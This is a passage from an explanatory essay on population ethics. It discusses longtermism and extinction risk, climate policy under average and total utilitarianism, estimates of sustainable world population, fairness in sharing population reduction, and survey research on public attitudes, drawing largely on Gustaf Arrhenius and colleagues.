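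The same question arises in another form for social contract theories, on which rules are just if suitably placed people would agree to them. Such theories need an account of who the parties are, even when the agreement itself affects who will exist. The Institute for Futures Studies lists two papers by Arrhenius on the subject, *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (1999) and, with Emil Andersson, *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations* (2021). If the contract is a bargain for mutual advantage, people born in 2200 have little to bargain with, because they can do nothing for or against anyone alive now. If the parties instead choose under fair conditions, not knowing who they will be, it matters whether they know that they will exist. In the earlier choice between one billion people at welfare 80 and ten billion at 10, parties who are sure of existing and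 want the highest expected welfare for themselves choose the first future, which is also the better one under average utilitarianism. If the parties are instead ten billion possible people, only a tenth of whom would exist in the first future, and they count never existing as zero, their expected welfare is 8 in the first future and 10 in the second. They therefore choose the second, which is the better one under total utilitarianism.

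### The longtermist case for preventing extinction

Human extinction is the extreme case, because everyone who would have lived after it is contingent. If existence can benefit people, their guardian angels would vote overwhelmingly against any avoidable risk of extinction. If it cannot, the angels would abstain, and extinction would count as a loss only to the people it killed and to others who would have existed anyway.

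Arrhenius did not apply the voting result to extinction. The list of his publications and talks at the Institute for Futures Studies includes no titles about longtermism or existential risk and only one about artificial intelligence, a 2019 chapter with three colleagues called *AI – nästa steg* ("AI: the next step"). In the 2015 talk he named extinction as a possible result of climate change. He discussed how to prevent it in the 2021 chapter with Budolfson and Spears, and in 2024 he helped to classify population growth as a risk. Any wider comparison between his work and longtermism comes from others.

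Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) started from a cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth. On that estimate, cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would save an expected 100 million lives. The same year, the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued from somewhat broader assumptions that humanity's long-term trajectory matters most.

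In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compared spending on the far future with buying malaria bednets, one of the best ways of helping people now. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so a billion dollars saves 250,000 lives. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts for a million years, about 10¹⁴ people are still to come. A billion dollars would then do as much good, in expectation, if it lowered the probability of extinction by 2.5 in a billion. Their other scenarios, with settled planets or conscious software, contain far more people. A 50 percent chance of no future people only halves the expected number, whereas a 1 percent chance of a future 10,000 times larger multiplies it by about 100.

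This calculation values future lives by adding up their welfare. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper concedes that extinction would not be so bad if we should care about improving people's lives but not about creating good ones. It adds that strong longtermism would still hold, because there are other ways to improve the far future. That answer works only if the people whose lives improve would exist either way, or if a better-off population is better even when it consists of different people. On the version of the vote in which contingent people have no stake, neither condition holds for most of the far future.

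### Whether ordinary development is enough

Arrhenius and colleagues discussed extinction because total utilitarianism seems to require much more spending on preventing it than average utilitarianism does, but they argued that it may not. Special measures such as deflecting asteroids may add little to the protection that economic growth, technical progress and human development already provide, since development might make devastating wars and pandemics less likely and produce technologies that help people survive. Average utilitarians would support development because it raises welfare, and total utilitarians because it also protects the future. In the chapter, they present this as a possibility and grant that humanity is not currently pursuing such policies.

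For total utilitarians to favour development, it has to reduce the risk of extinction about as much as anything else the same money could buy. Suppose there are 10¹⁴ people to come, and one programme lowers the risk by 10 in 100,000 while another lowers it by 11 in 100,000. The difference is worth a billion lives in expectation, more than almost any gain in present welfare could make up for. Greaves and MacAskill thought it unlikely that bednets, a similar case, would turn out to be best for the far future too. They called this a "surprising and suspicious convergence", a phrase they took from an earlier essay. They also noted that technological progress creates new extinction risks as well as protecting against old ones. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, for example, are products of development.

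Asteroids are also a convenient example for the chapter. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that $100 spent on detecting them saves about 300,000 future lives in expectation, while $100 spent on preventing pandemics saves about 200 million. Even if development makes asteroid defence unnecessary, it may not do the same for pandemic prevention.

Alexandrie and Eden (2025) offer an argument that helps the chapter in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* They accept that all future lives count equally but question what happens after a disaster that some people survive. Longtermists usually assume that the population recovers, so that only extinction means losing the whole future. But if a war kills half the people and destroys half the factories, each survivor has as much capital to work with as before. In a standard economic model, wages and decisions about children then stay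 the same, and the population remains half what it would have been for as long as the model holds. On this model, preventing such a war is as valuable, in proportion to the lives at stake, as preventing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden also construct a programme of bednets and investment whose estimated cost-effectiveness is about a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for pandemics, though they warn against taking the number literally. If they are right, ordinary policies can compete with extinction prevention even on the total view. But their argument doesn't show whether governments should choose the same policies on the average view.

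Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, tested whether the two views agree when climate policy itself affects the chance of extinction. Their model compares business as usual with a policy that limits warming to 3 degrees and one that limits it to 2. The background risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 a year, and each degree of warming beyond the first adds to it. The model discounts future people's welfare only for the chance that they will never exist. The table gives the preferred policy when the model puts fairly heavy weight on equality between richer and poorer generations.

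| Extra yearly risk of extinction per degree | Average utilitarianism | Total utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 degrees | 3 degrees |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 degrees | 2 degrees |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 2 degrees | 2 degrees |

Average and total utilitarianism agree on climate policy if warming adds either no risk of extinction or a substantial one, but disagree if the added risk is in between. With slightly more weight on equality and an added risk of 1 in 10 million, they disagree as much as possible. Average utilitarianism prefers business as usual, because future generations will be richer anyway, while total utilitarianism prefers the 2-degree policy.

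The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the existential risk from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. Spread over a hundred years with average warming of 3 degrees, that is roughly 5 in a million per degree per year, well inside the range where the theories disagree. The comparison is rough, since Ord's figure also covers permanent collapse without extinction, but it gives no reason to hope that the real risk falls where the theories agree.

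Méjean and colleagues conclude that the risk of extinction matters more to the choice of policy than the ordinary damage from warming. On the total view, an extinction risk of just 1 in 10 million per degree of warming was enough to justify the 3-degree policy over business as usual, even with all other damage left out. Whether the views agree depends on the extinction risk, which nobody knows. The researchers assumed these risks rather than estimating them, and they admit that there is "little, if any, empirical basis" for the background rate. Their model also cannot test whether development protects humanity, because growth in it does not reduce the risk of extinction.

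### What present people would pay for

The two views might still agree in practice if, as Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the interests of people alive today already justify far more spending on prevention. The 2021 chapter does not make this argument. Relying mainly on Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley see at least a 17 percent chance that nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI will cause a disaster that kills at least five billion people in the next century. Their proposed measures, including vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens and work on AI safety, would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years.

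Their calculation assumes the package would lower the risk over the decade by a tenth of a percentage point. Each American's risk of death would then fall by about 0.055 points, saving 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. The package therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit test without giving any value to the existence of future generations.

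The argument's weak point is its estimate of a tenth of a percentage point, which rests on Shulman and Thornley's judgement. The benefits cover the costs only if the true figure is at least about 0.06 percentage points, though they consider 0.5 more realistic and their other assumptions are cautious. Even with this weakness, the argument is a firmer basis for agreement than the hope that growth will provide protection, because it does not require development to be the best protection available. It also supports the targeted spending that Arrhenius and colleagues thought might be unnecessary.

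People who agree on this package could still disagree about how much further to go. Shulman and Thornley say that the longtermist argument "overshoots", since it would also justify extreme sacrifices by living people for tiny reductions in risk. Their example is sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. They think that a government which imposed such sacrifices would lose its voters' support, and that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They would accept some refuges if present people were willing to pay for them.

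They call the longtermist policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. That is a reasonable prediction about real elections. Whether it is also an objection in principle depends on who should have a vote. If Arrhenius's guardian angels could take part and existence can benefit people, voters would probably approve the sacrifices by a large majority. A longtermist who finds that result alarming has a reason to doubt the weighted vote, and perhaps the sum of welfare behind it.

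### Population growth as an existential risk

Longtermists fear that there will be too few future people, but a growing population may also endanger the future. In *Sustainable Population in the Time of Climate Change* (Arrhenius, Duus-Otterström et al., 2024), Arrhenius and three co-authors call population growth an existential risk only "in a weak sense". If numbers grow faster than societies can adapt, people may do irreparable harm to the biosphere and leave later generations with very hard choices. Growth may thus contribute to what Ord calls the "destruction of humanity's long-term potential". They say it is not an existential risk in the strict sense, for which they quote Bostrom on threats of "premature extinction".

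The two definitions seem to differ partly because the quotation omits the end of Bostrom's. His full definition also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for a desirable future, so it is close to Ord's. Even the weak classification seems generous, because the permanent loss of species and wild places, though a serious harm, would destroy humanity's potential only if what remained could no longer support a good future for the people living in it.

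## How many people the Earth can sustain and who should bear a reduction

The 2024 report by Arrhenius and colleagues came out of a project he led from November 2021 to November 2023, funded by the Global Challenges Foundation. In *Global population growth*, Kolk, Arrhenius and colleagues (2022) had set out the project's two questions, which were how many people could live sustainably on Earth at a given level of wellbeing and, if the population ought to stop growing or shrink, how that could happen in an ethically acceptable way.

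Different members of the team wrote the parts of the report fairly independently. The demographer Martin Kolk, Arrhenius, the sociologist Malcolm Fairbrother and the philosopher Joe Roussos described global population growth. Arrhenius wrote about birth rates and climate change with Spears, and about fairness with the political theorist Göran Duus-Otterström. Fairbrother, Kolk and the psychologist Kirsti Jylhä reported on public attitudes. Kolk and Emma Engström, who studies technological development, estimated a maximum population. A philosopher and a scholar of technology wrote the last part, which is about food.

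### From 3.6 to 28.6 billion people

Engström and Kolk started from an equation that environmental scientists have used for decades:

I = P × A × T

In the equation I = P × A × T, I is environmental impact, P is population, A is affluence (income per person) and T is technology, meaning the impact of each unit of income. They measured everything relative to 2020, so I = 1 means the same impact as in that year. To find the largest possible population in 2100, they fixed I at 1 and assumed that income per person would be 4.54 times its 2020 level. This gives P = 1/(4.54 × T), so the largest possible population depends on how clean technology becomes.

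They estimated this in three ways. If the trend since the 1960s continues, greenhouse gas emissions per unit of income fall to 9 percent of their 2020 level, which allows 2.45 times the 2020 population of 7.8 billion. In published scenarios of the kind the IPCC uses, they fall to 6 percent, which allows 3.67 times the 2020 population. The third method uses STIRPAT, a statistical model based on estimates of how impact has varied with population and income. In it, emissions rise in proportion to population to the power 1.12 and income per person to the power 0.58. If income per person is 4.54 times its 2020 level, keeping emissions constant requires a population only 0.46 times as large as in 2020.

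| Largest population in 2100, in billions | Greenhouse gases at 2020 level | Land use at 2020 level |
|---|---|---|
| Past trend extended | 19.1 | 24.6 |
| STIRPAT | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Published scenarios | 28.6 | 9.0 |

The eightfold range for greenhouse gases comes almost entirely from different assumptions about technology. At the STIRPAT maximum, emissions per unit of income are still 48 percent of their 2020 level, compared with 6 percent in the published scenarios. The report finds some reason to favour the lower figures, because STIRPAT is the most widely accepted of the three methods. But a model that describes past emissions well can still predict emissions in 2100 poorly, and this one doesn't allow for a switch to clean energy beyond what rising incomes have brought in the past.

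The STIRPAT maximum of 3.6 billion also assumes that people in 2100 will be four and a half times as rich as people were in 2020. If incomes only doubled by 2100, the maximum would be about 5.4 billion, and if they did not grow at all, it would be 7.8 billion, the 2020 population.

None of the greenhouse gas figures is a sustainable population in the ordinary sense. Holding emissions at the 2020 level of 55 billion tonnes a year would lead to about 4 degrees of warming, which Engström and Kolk call unacceptable. Setting emissions to zero doesn't fix the calculation, because zero emissions would be compatible with any number of people if technology became perfectly clean and with no number otherwise. The land-use column is more informative, because keeping farmland and managed forest at their present area is a target someone might defend. But there too, the largest figure is more than six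 times the smallest.

The part on food gives some support to higher numbers. It starts from a goal of 50 percent more food by 2100 and works backwards to the technology required: vertical farms for vegetables, grains engineered to use the more efficient photosynthesis found in maize, and convincing substitutes for meat and dairy. If all three spread widely and carbon-free power is plentiful, food production could be climate neutral by 2100 and feed slightly more people than are alive now. This method identifies changes that would be enough to meet the goal, but gives little indication of how likely they are.

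### Why lower birth rates come too late for the climate

All else equal, a population 1 percent smaller emits about 1 percent less carbon. Arrhenius and Spears accept this estimate but argue that lower birth rates would work too slowly to replace climate policy. Each year's births change the population only slightly because the population, like the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, has built up over a century.

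They imagine a year in which nobody is born. The world has about 8.1 billion people, and in a normal year about 140 million are born and 60 million die, so the population would reach 8.18 billion. Without births it would be 8.04 billion, which is 1.7 percent lower. (The report gives 2.5 percent because it rounds the totals to 8.2 and 8.0 billion before comparing them.) A 1.7 percent cut in one year's emissions is less than a billion tonnes, under a thousandth of the carbon dioxide that people have already emitted. The example understates the effect a little, because those 140 million people would also be absent in later years, though each would have emitted less and less as economies decarbonised.

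Population momentum causes a further delay. In a country where birth rates have been high, there are more girls than women of childbearing age. When those girls grow up, the number of births can keep rising even if each has fewer children than her mother did. Arrhenius and Duus-Otterström cite a projection in which women everywhere come to have one child on average sometime between 2030 and 2050. In this projection, the world population keeps growing for a few decades and stays above 6 billion until about 2075. It reaches 3 billion only around 2130, long after governments aim to reach zero emissions.

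Budolfson and Spears used the DICE model to estimate how population momentum affects temperature. They assumed an impossible policy that moved every country to replacement fertility, about two children per woman, in 2015. The world would still have had 9 billion people in 2060, compared with more than 10.2 billion in the UN's 2017 middle forecast. With no other climate policy, peak warming fell from 7.1 degrees to 6.4. Because the inputs are old, the difference is more useful than either temperature. A reduction of 0.7 degrees would be well worth having, but it isn't achievable. Birth rates have the most room to fall in sub-Saharan Africa, where emissions per person are low and where women in the countries with the largest families say in surveys that they want large families. Better access to contraception may therefore not be enough to bring birth rates down quickly.

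Arrhenius and Spears add that the population will probably shrink without any policy. Two-thirds of people live in countries where fertility is below replacement. In 2019 the UN expected 10.9 billion people in 2100. In its 2022 forecast, which the report uses, the population peaks at about 10.4 billion in the 2080s. The 2024 revision lowered the peak to about 10.3 billion. A statistical model they cite gives a 90 percent chance that global fertility will still be below replacement in 2300. The population could then fall as fast as it once rose. The team disagreed about how far the decline would go.

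The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2017), in *Climate change and optimum population*, raised a different doubt about the climate benefit of a smaller population. Peak warming depends almost entirely on how much carbon dioxide people emit in total, rather than on when they emit it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world stops emitting after another 500 billion person-years, each of which adds 4 tonnes. Ten billion people would reach that point in 50 years and five billion in 100, but both would emit 2,000 billion tonnes, so peak warming would be the same. Greaves uses the term "population spreading" for cases like this, where the same number of people live, with the same lifetime emissions, over a longer period.

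That conclusion holds only in a deliberately simple model, and Greaves went on to reject two of its assumptions. The sun delivers the same energy each year regardless of population, so clean sources can meet a larger share of each person's energy use when fewer people are alive at once. Slower warming also does less damage, even if it reaches the same peak. Some trees, for example, can shift their range by only about a kilometre a decade, while suitable climates may move 10 or 20 kilometres in that time. The effect on clean energy research is less clear, because a smaller population has fewer researchers, but they have more years to learn from one another's results. Greaves concluded that a smaller population would probably help, though for reasons less simple and less certain than "fewer people, fewer emissions".

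Her model and the argument from momentum rest on opposite assumptions about clean technology. Arrhenius and Spears expect emissions per person to fall over time, whatever the size of the population. If so, fewer people would emit less in total before the transition is complete, and the benefit is small only because population size changes so slowly. In her model, the transition happens only after a certain number of people have lived, so a smaller population delays it. Reality is probably somewhere in between, and on either assumption fertility policy is a poor substitute for cutting emissions directly.

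### The long-run case for fewer people

In a 2026 editorial for The Journal of Population and Sustainability, David Samways draws the opposite conclusion from population momentum. He argues that if lower fertility takes many decades to have an effect, that is a reason to start earlier. He cites an analysis in which population growth cancelled more than three-quarters of the emissions savings from technical improvements between 1990 and 2019. The journal receives support from the campaigning charity Population Matters but is editorially independent.

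That figure concerns the past and does not show how much a policy begun now could prevent. Samways himself grants that cheap solar power may let much of Africa develop without first relying on fossil fuels. His point about starting early applies better to problems that will still exist in a century. Arrhenius and Spears agree that in the long run population has a proportional effect on nearly all environmental problems, and they single out land use. A person born in 2130 may use no fossil fuel but will still need to eat. Engström and Kolk likewise think that cleaning up energy is more feasible than stopping people from turning forests into farmland, a major cause of species loss.

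The philosopher Philip Cafaro makes biodiversity central to his account of overpopulation. As Samways reports his definition, the world is overpopulated if people are degrading ecosystems that future human wellbeing depends on, or displacing other species enough to cause a mass extinction. Unprecedented human numbers must also be part of the cause, and the harm must be one that a smaller population would greatly reduce. Cafaro thinks the world now meets these conditions, and he points to parts of Europe where wildlife has recovered as the human population declined.

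Lower consumption would greatly reduce the same harms, so the definition alone cannot show that population is what should change. Cafaro accepts that all three factors in the equation matter, but argues that smaller families are cheaper and more popular than lower consumption, and easier to achieve than transforming technology. He may well be right, but the definition gives no weight to the lives that a smaller population would leave out. Arrhenius's work on optimal population size began with the question of whether those lives count.

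Cafaro had earlier argued, in *Climate Ethics and Population Policy*, that three widely shared positions in climate ethics, on acceptable risk, unacceptable harm and a right to economic development, "necessarily imply support for voluntary population control". "Necessarily" is too strong if population momentum prevents such a policy from reducing the risks in time. The argument from biodiversity avoids this problem, because species will need habitat in 2130 as much as in 2050.

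### Dividing up a reduction

Some advocates of a smaller population have proposed specific figures. Theodore Lianos and Anastasia Pseiridis calculated in 2016 that about 3.1 billion people could live sustainably at the average European standard of living. Cafaro suggested two to three billion. He wants governments to make one-child families the norm through incentives and persuasion, without coercion.

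Arrhenius and Duus-Otterström ask which countries' populations would have to shrink. No treaty or international body could currently decide this, and governments disagree about whether fertility should fall or rise. In 2016, 83 percent of African countries told the UN they wanted lower fertility, while 66 percent of European countries wanted it to rise.

Lianos and Pseiridis proposed dividing the target population of 3.1 billion among countries in proportion to their arable land and permanent cropland, a rule Arrhenius and Duus-Otterström call the Arable Land Principle. China has 8.17 percent of this land, so it would be allowed about 253 million people, and its population would have to fall by more than a billion. The population of the United States could grow somewhat.

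China would never agree to this, but Arrhenius and Duus-Otterström think the principle would be wrong even if it did. The amount of fertile land in a country is morally arbitrary and a poor reason for telling its people to have fewer children. The principle also assumes that each country should grow its own food. Nobody expects every country to mine its own iron ore, and a country that trades can support more people than its own fields can feed. Lianos and Pseiridis offered farmland only as a first approximation to a country's ability to feed its people, but both objections would still apply to a better measure.

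Their next objection applies to every national population target, however one calculates it. The purpose of having fewer people is to reduce environmental impact, which also depends on how people live. A target of 3.1 billion makes sense only for a particular standard of living, and a country should be free to choose a lower standard and more people. In Engström and Kolk's figures, for example, the STIRPAT maximum more than doubles if incomes stay at the 2020 level. An advocate of reduction could reply by setting a limit on impact and letting each country choose its mix of population size and consumption. But that would mean giving up the population target, as Arrhenius and Duus-Otterström wanted.

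They also argue that if reducing the population is a burden, justice concerns how that burden is shared, so a country that would rather not shrink should be able to pay another to shrink by more than its share. The philosopher Simon Caney criticised proposals for equal emission rights for treating one good in isolation, when what matters is everything a person has. They borrow this criticism and conclude that population reduction belongs under a general theory of justice and should not have principles of its own.

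The buyout is the least comfortable part of Arrhenius and Duus-Otterström's argument. Rich countries would be the likely buyers and poor ones the likely sellers, so payments could go towards having fewer children in the places where earlier population programmes did the most harm. The report's account of the last century includes forced sterilisations and abortions in programmes that western organisations supported. Arrhenius and Duus-Otterström set aside the ethics of implementation, which is reasonable when criticising a principle, but anyone who wanted to put the buyout into practice would have to address it first.

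### What the public thinks

Swedes largely accept the environmental argument for having fewer children, but show little sign of acting on it. Jylhä, Kolk and Fairbrother (2025) used two Swedish surveys in *Attitudes towards childbearing, population, and the environment*, the published version of the project's first attitude study. A general survey of 8,027 people asked about worries, children and plans for more, and a survey of 683 people asked directly about population and the environment. Most respondents to the smaller survey thought that environmental considerations should influence the decision to have a child, both because of the world the child would live in and because of the effect of a larger population. A substantial minority wanted measures to limit population, in Sweden and in developing countries.

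In the larger survey, worry about climate change had almost no connection with family size. The supplement to *Attitudes towards childbearing, population, and the environment* gives a correlation of −0.04 with the number of children people had and −0.02 with the number they considered ideal, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. *Fertility intentions and fertility decline in Sweden*, using Swedish survey data from 2021, also reports that worry about climate change on its own is not associated with lower intentions to have children, although worry about global developments in general is. These surveys questioned people at a single time, and having children may itself change what people worry about, so the results cannot rule out an effect of climate worry on some would-be parents.

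The supplement also suggests that support for limiting births in poor countries has less to do with the climate than one might expect. Such support had practically no correlation with climate worry (0.03) and modest correlations with approval of hierarchy between social groups (0.22) and authoritarian attitudes (0.24). A weak link with climate worry appears when the analysis controls for other attitudes.

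The project's second study was an online experiment in which people compared possible futures. The report gives no sample size. Most participants preferred a smaller population with very good lives to a larger one with more total wellbeing but a lower average, as Arrhenius and Campbell expected most people would. Participants also strongly disliked inequality. Fairbrother, Kolk and Jylhä infer that limits on population growth should in principle be acceptable to the public, but not if they seem unfair to poorer families. Even the inference about acceptance in principle is optimistic, because someone can prefer a less crowded future and still object to a government that tries to bring it about.

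Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues (2021), in *Governing for Future Generations*, studied what makes people willing to pay for policies that mainly benefit people not yet born. In 2019 they surveyed 1,084 people in Sweden, 1,298 in Spain, 1,176 in South Korea and 1,165 in China, all from online panels. Each person answered questions about policies to reduce either global warming or the national debt, assigned at random. Some versions of the questions named a method, such as higher taxes or research into new technology.

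Most people in all four countries said they cared about future generations. The share who chose at least 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 ranged from 54 percent in South Korea to 95 percent in China. Those who cared more supported the policies more, but trust in the national parliament was a stronger predictor of support than concern was, in every country and for both kinds of policy. Confidence that the policies will work seems to explain much of the link between trust and support. The link shrank by 70 percent when Fairbrother and colleagues accounted for that confidence and for people's willingness to make sacrifices.

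One part of the study was a true experiment. Some respondents judged how much future people would gain if the government reduced warming or debt, and others judged the gain if it only said it was introducing policies to do so. Everywhere except China, people expected less from the announcement. However, the main finding about trust is a correlation, and the samples were better educated than the populations they came from. Among the Chinese respondents, 86 percent had studied beyond secondary school.

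Economists often argue that we owe less to future people if they will be richer than we are. Few respondents seem to have reasoned this way, since those who expected living standards to rise were more willing to make sacrifices. The most likely explanation is that people who trust their institutions also expect things to go well.

Trust in politicians' competence may matter more than trust in their integrity. In *Political trust and public support for climate policy in Europe*, a survey of Sweden, Germany, Spain and Poland, people who considered politicians competent were more likely to support climate policy, but opinions about politicians' integrity were not linked to support. Where trust is low, people may want stronger safeguards. *Potential Institutions for Future Generations*, another survey from Arrhenius's institute, found that bodies with the power to punish were especially popular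 in lower-income countries.

The pattern may be different for population policy. In the smaller Swedish survey by Jylhä and colleagues, people with less political trust were slightly more likely to want limits on births, with correlations of −0.09 for limits in Sweden and −0.13 for limits in developing countries. These correlations are weak and come from one country, but they run in the opposite direction from the results on climate and debt. Winning people's trust may therefore help a government tax carbon but not limit births.
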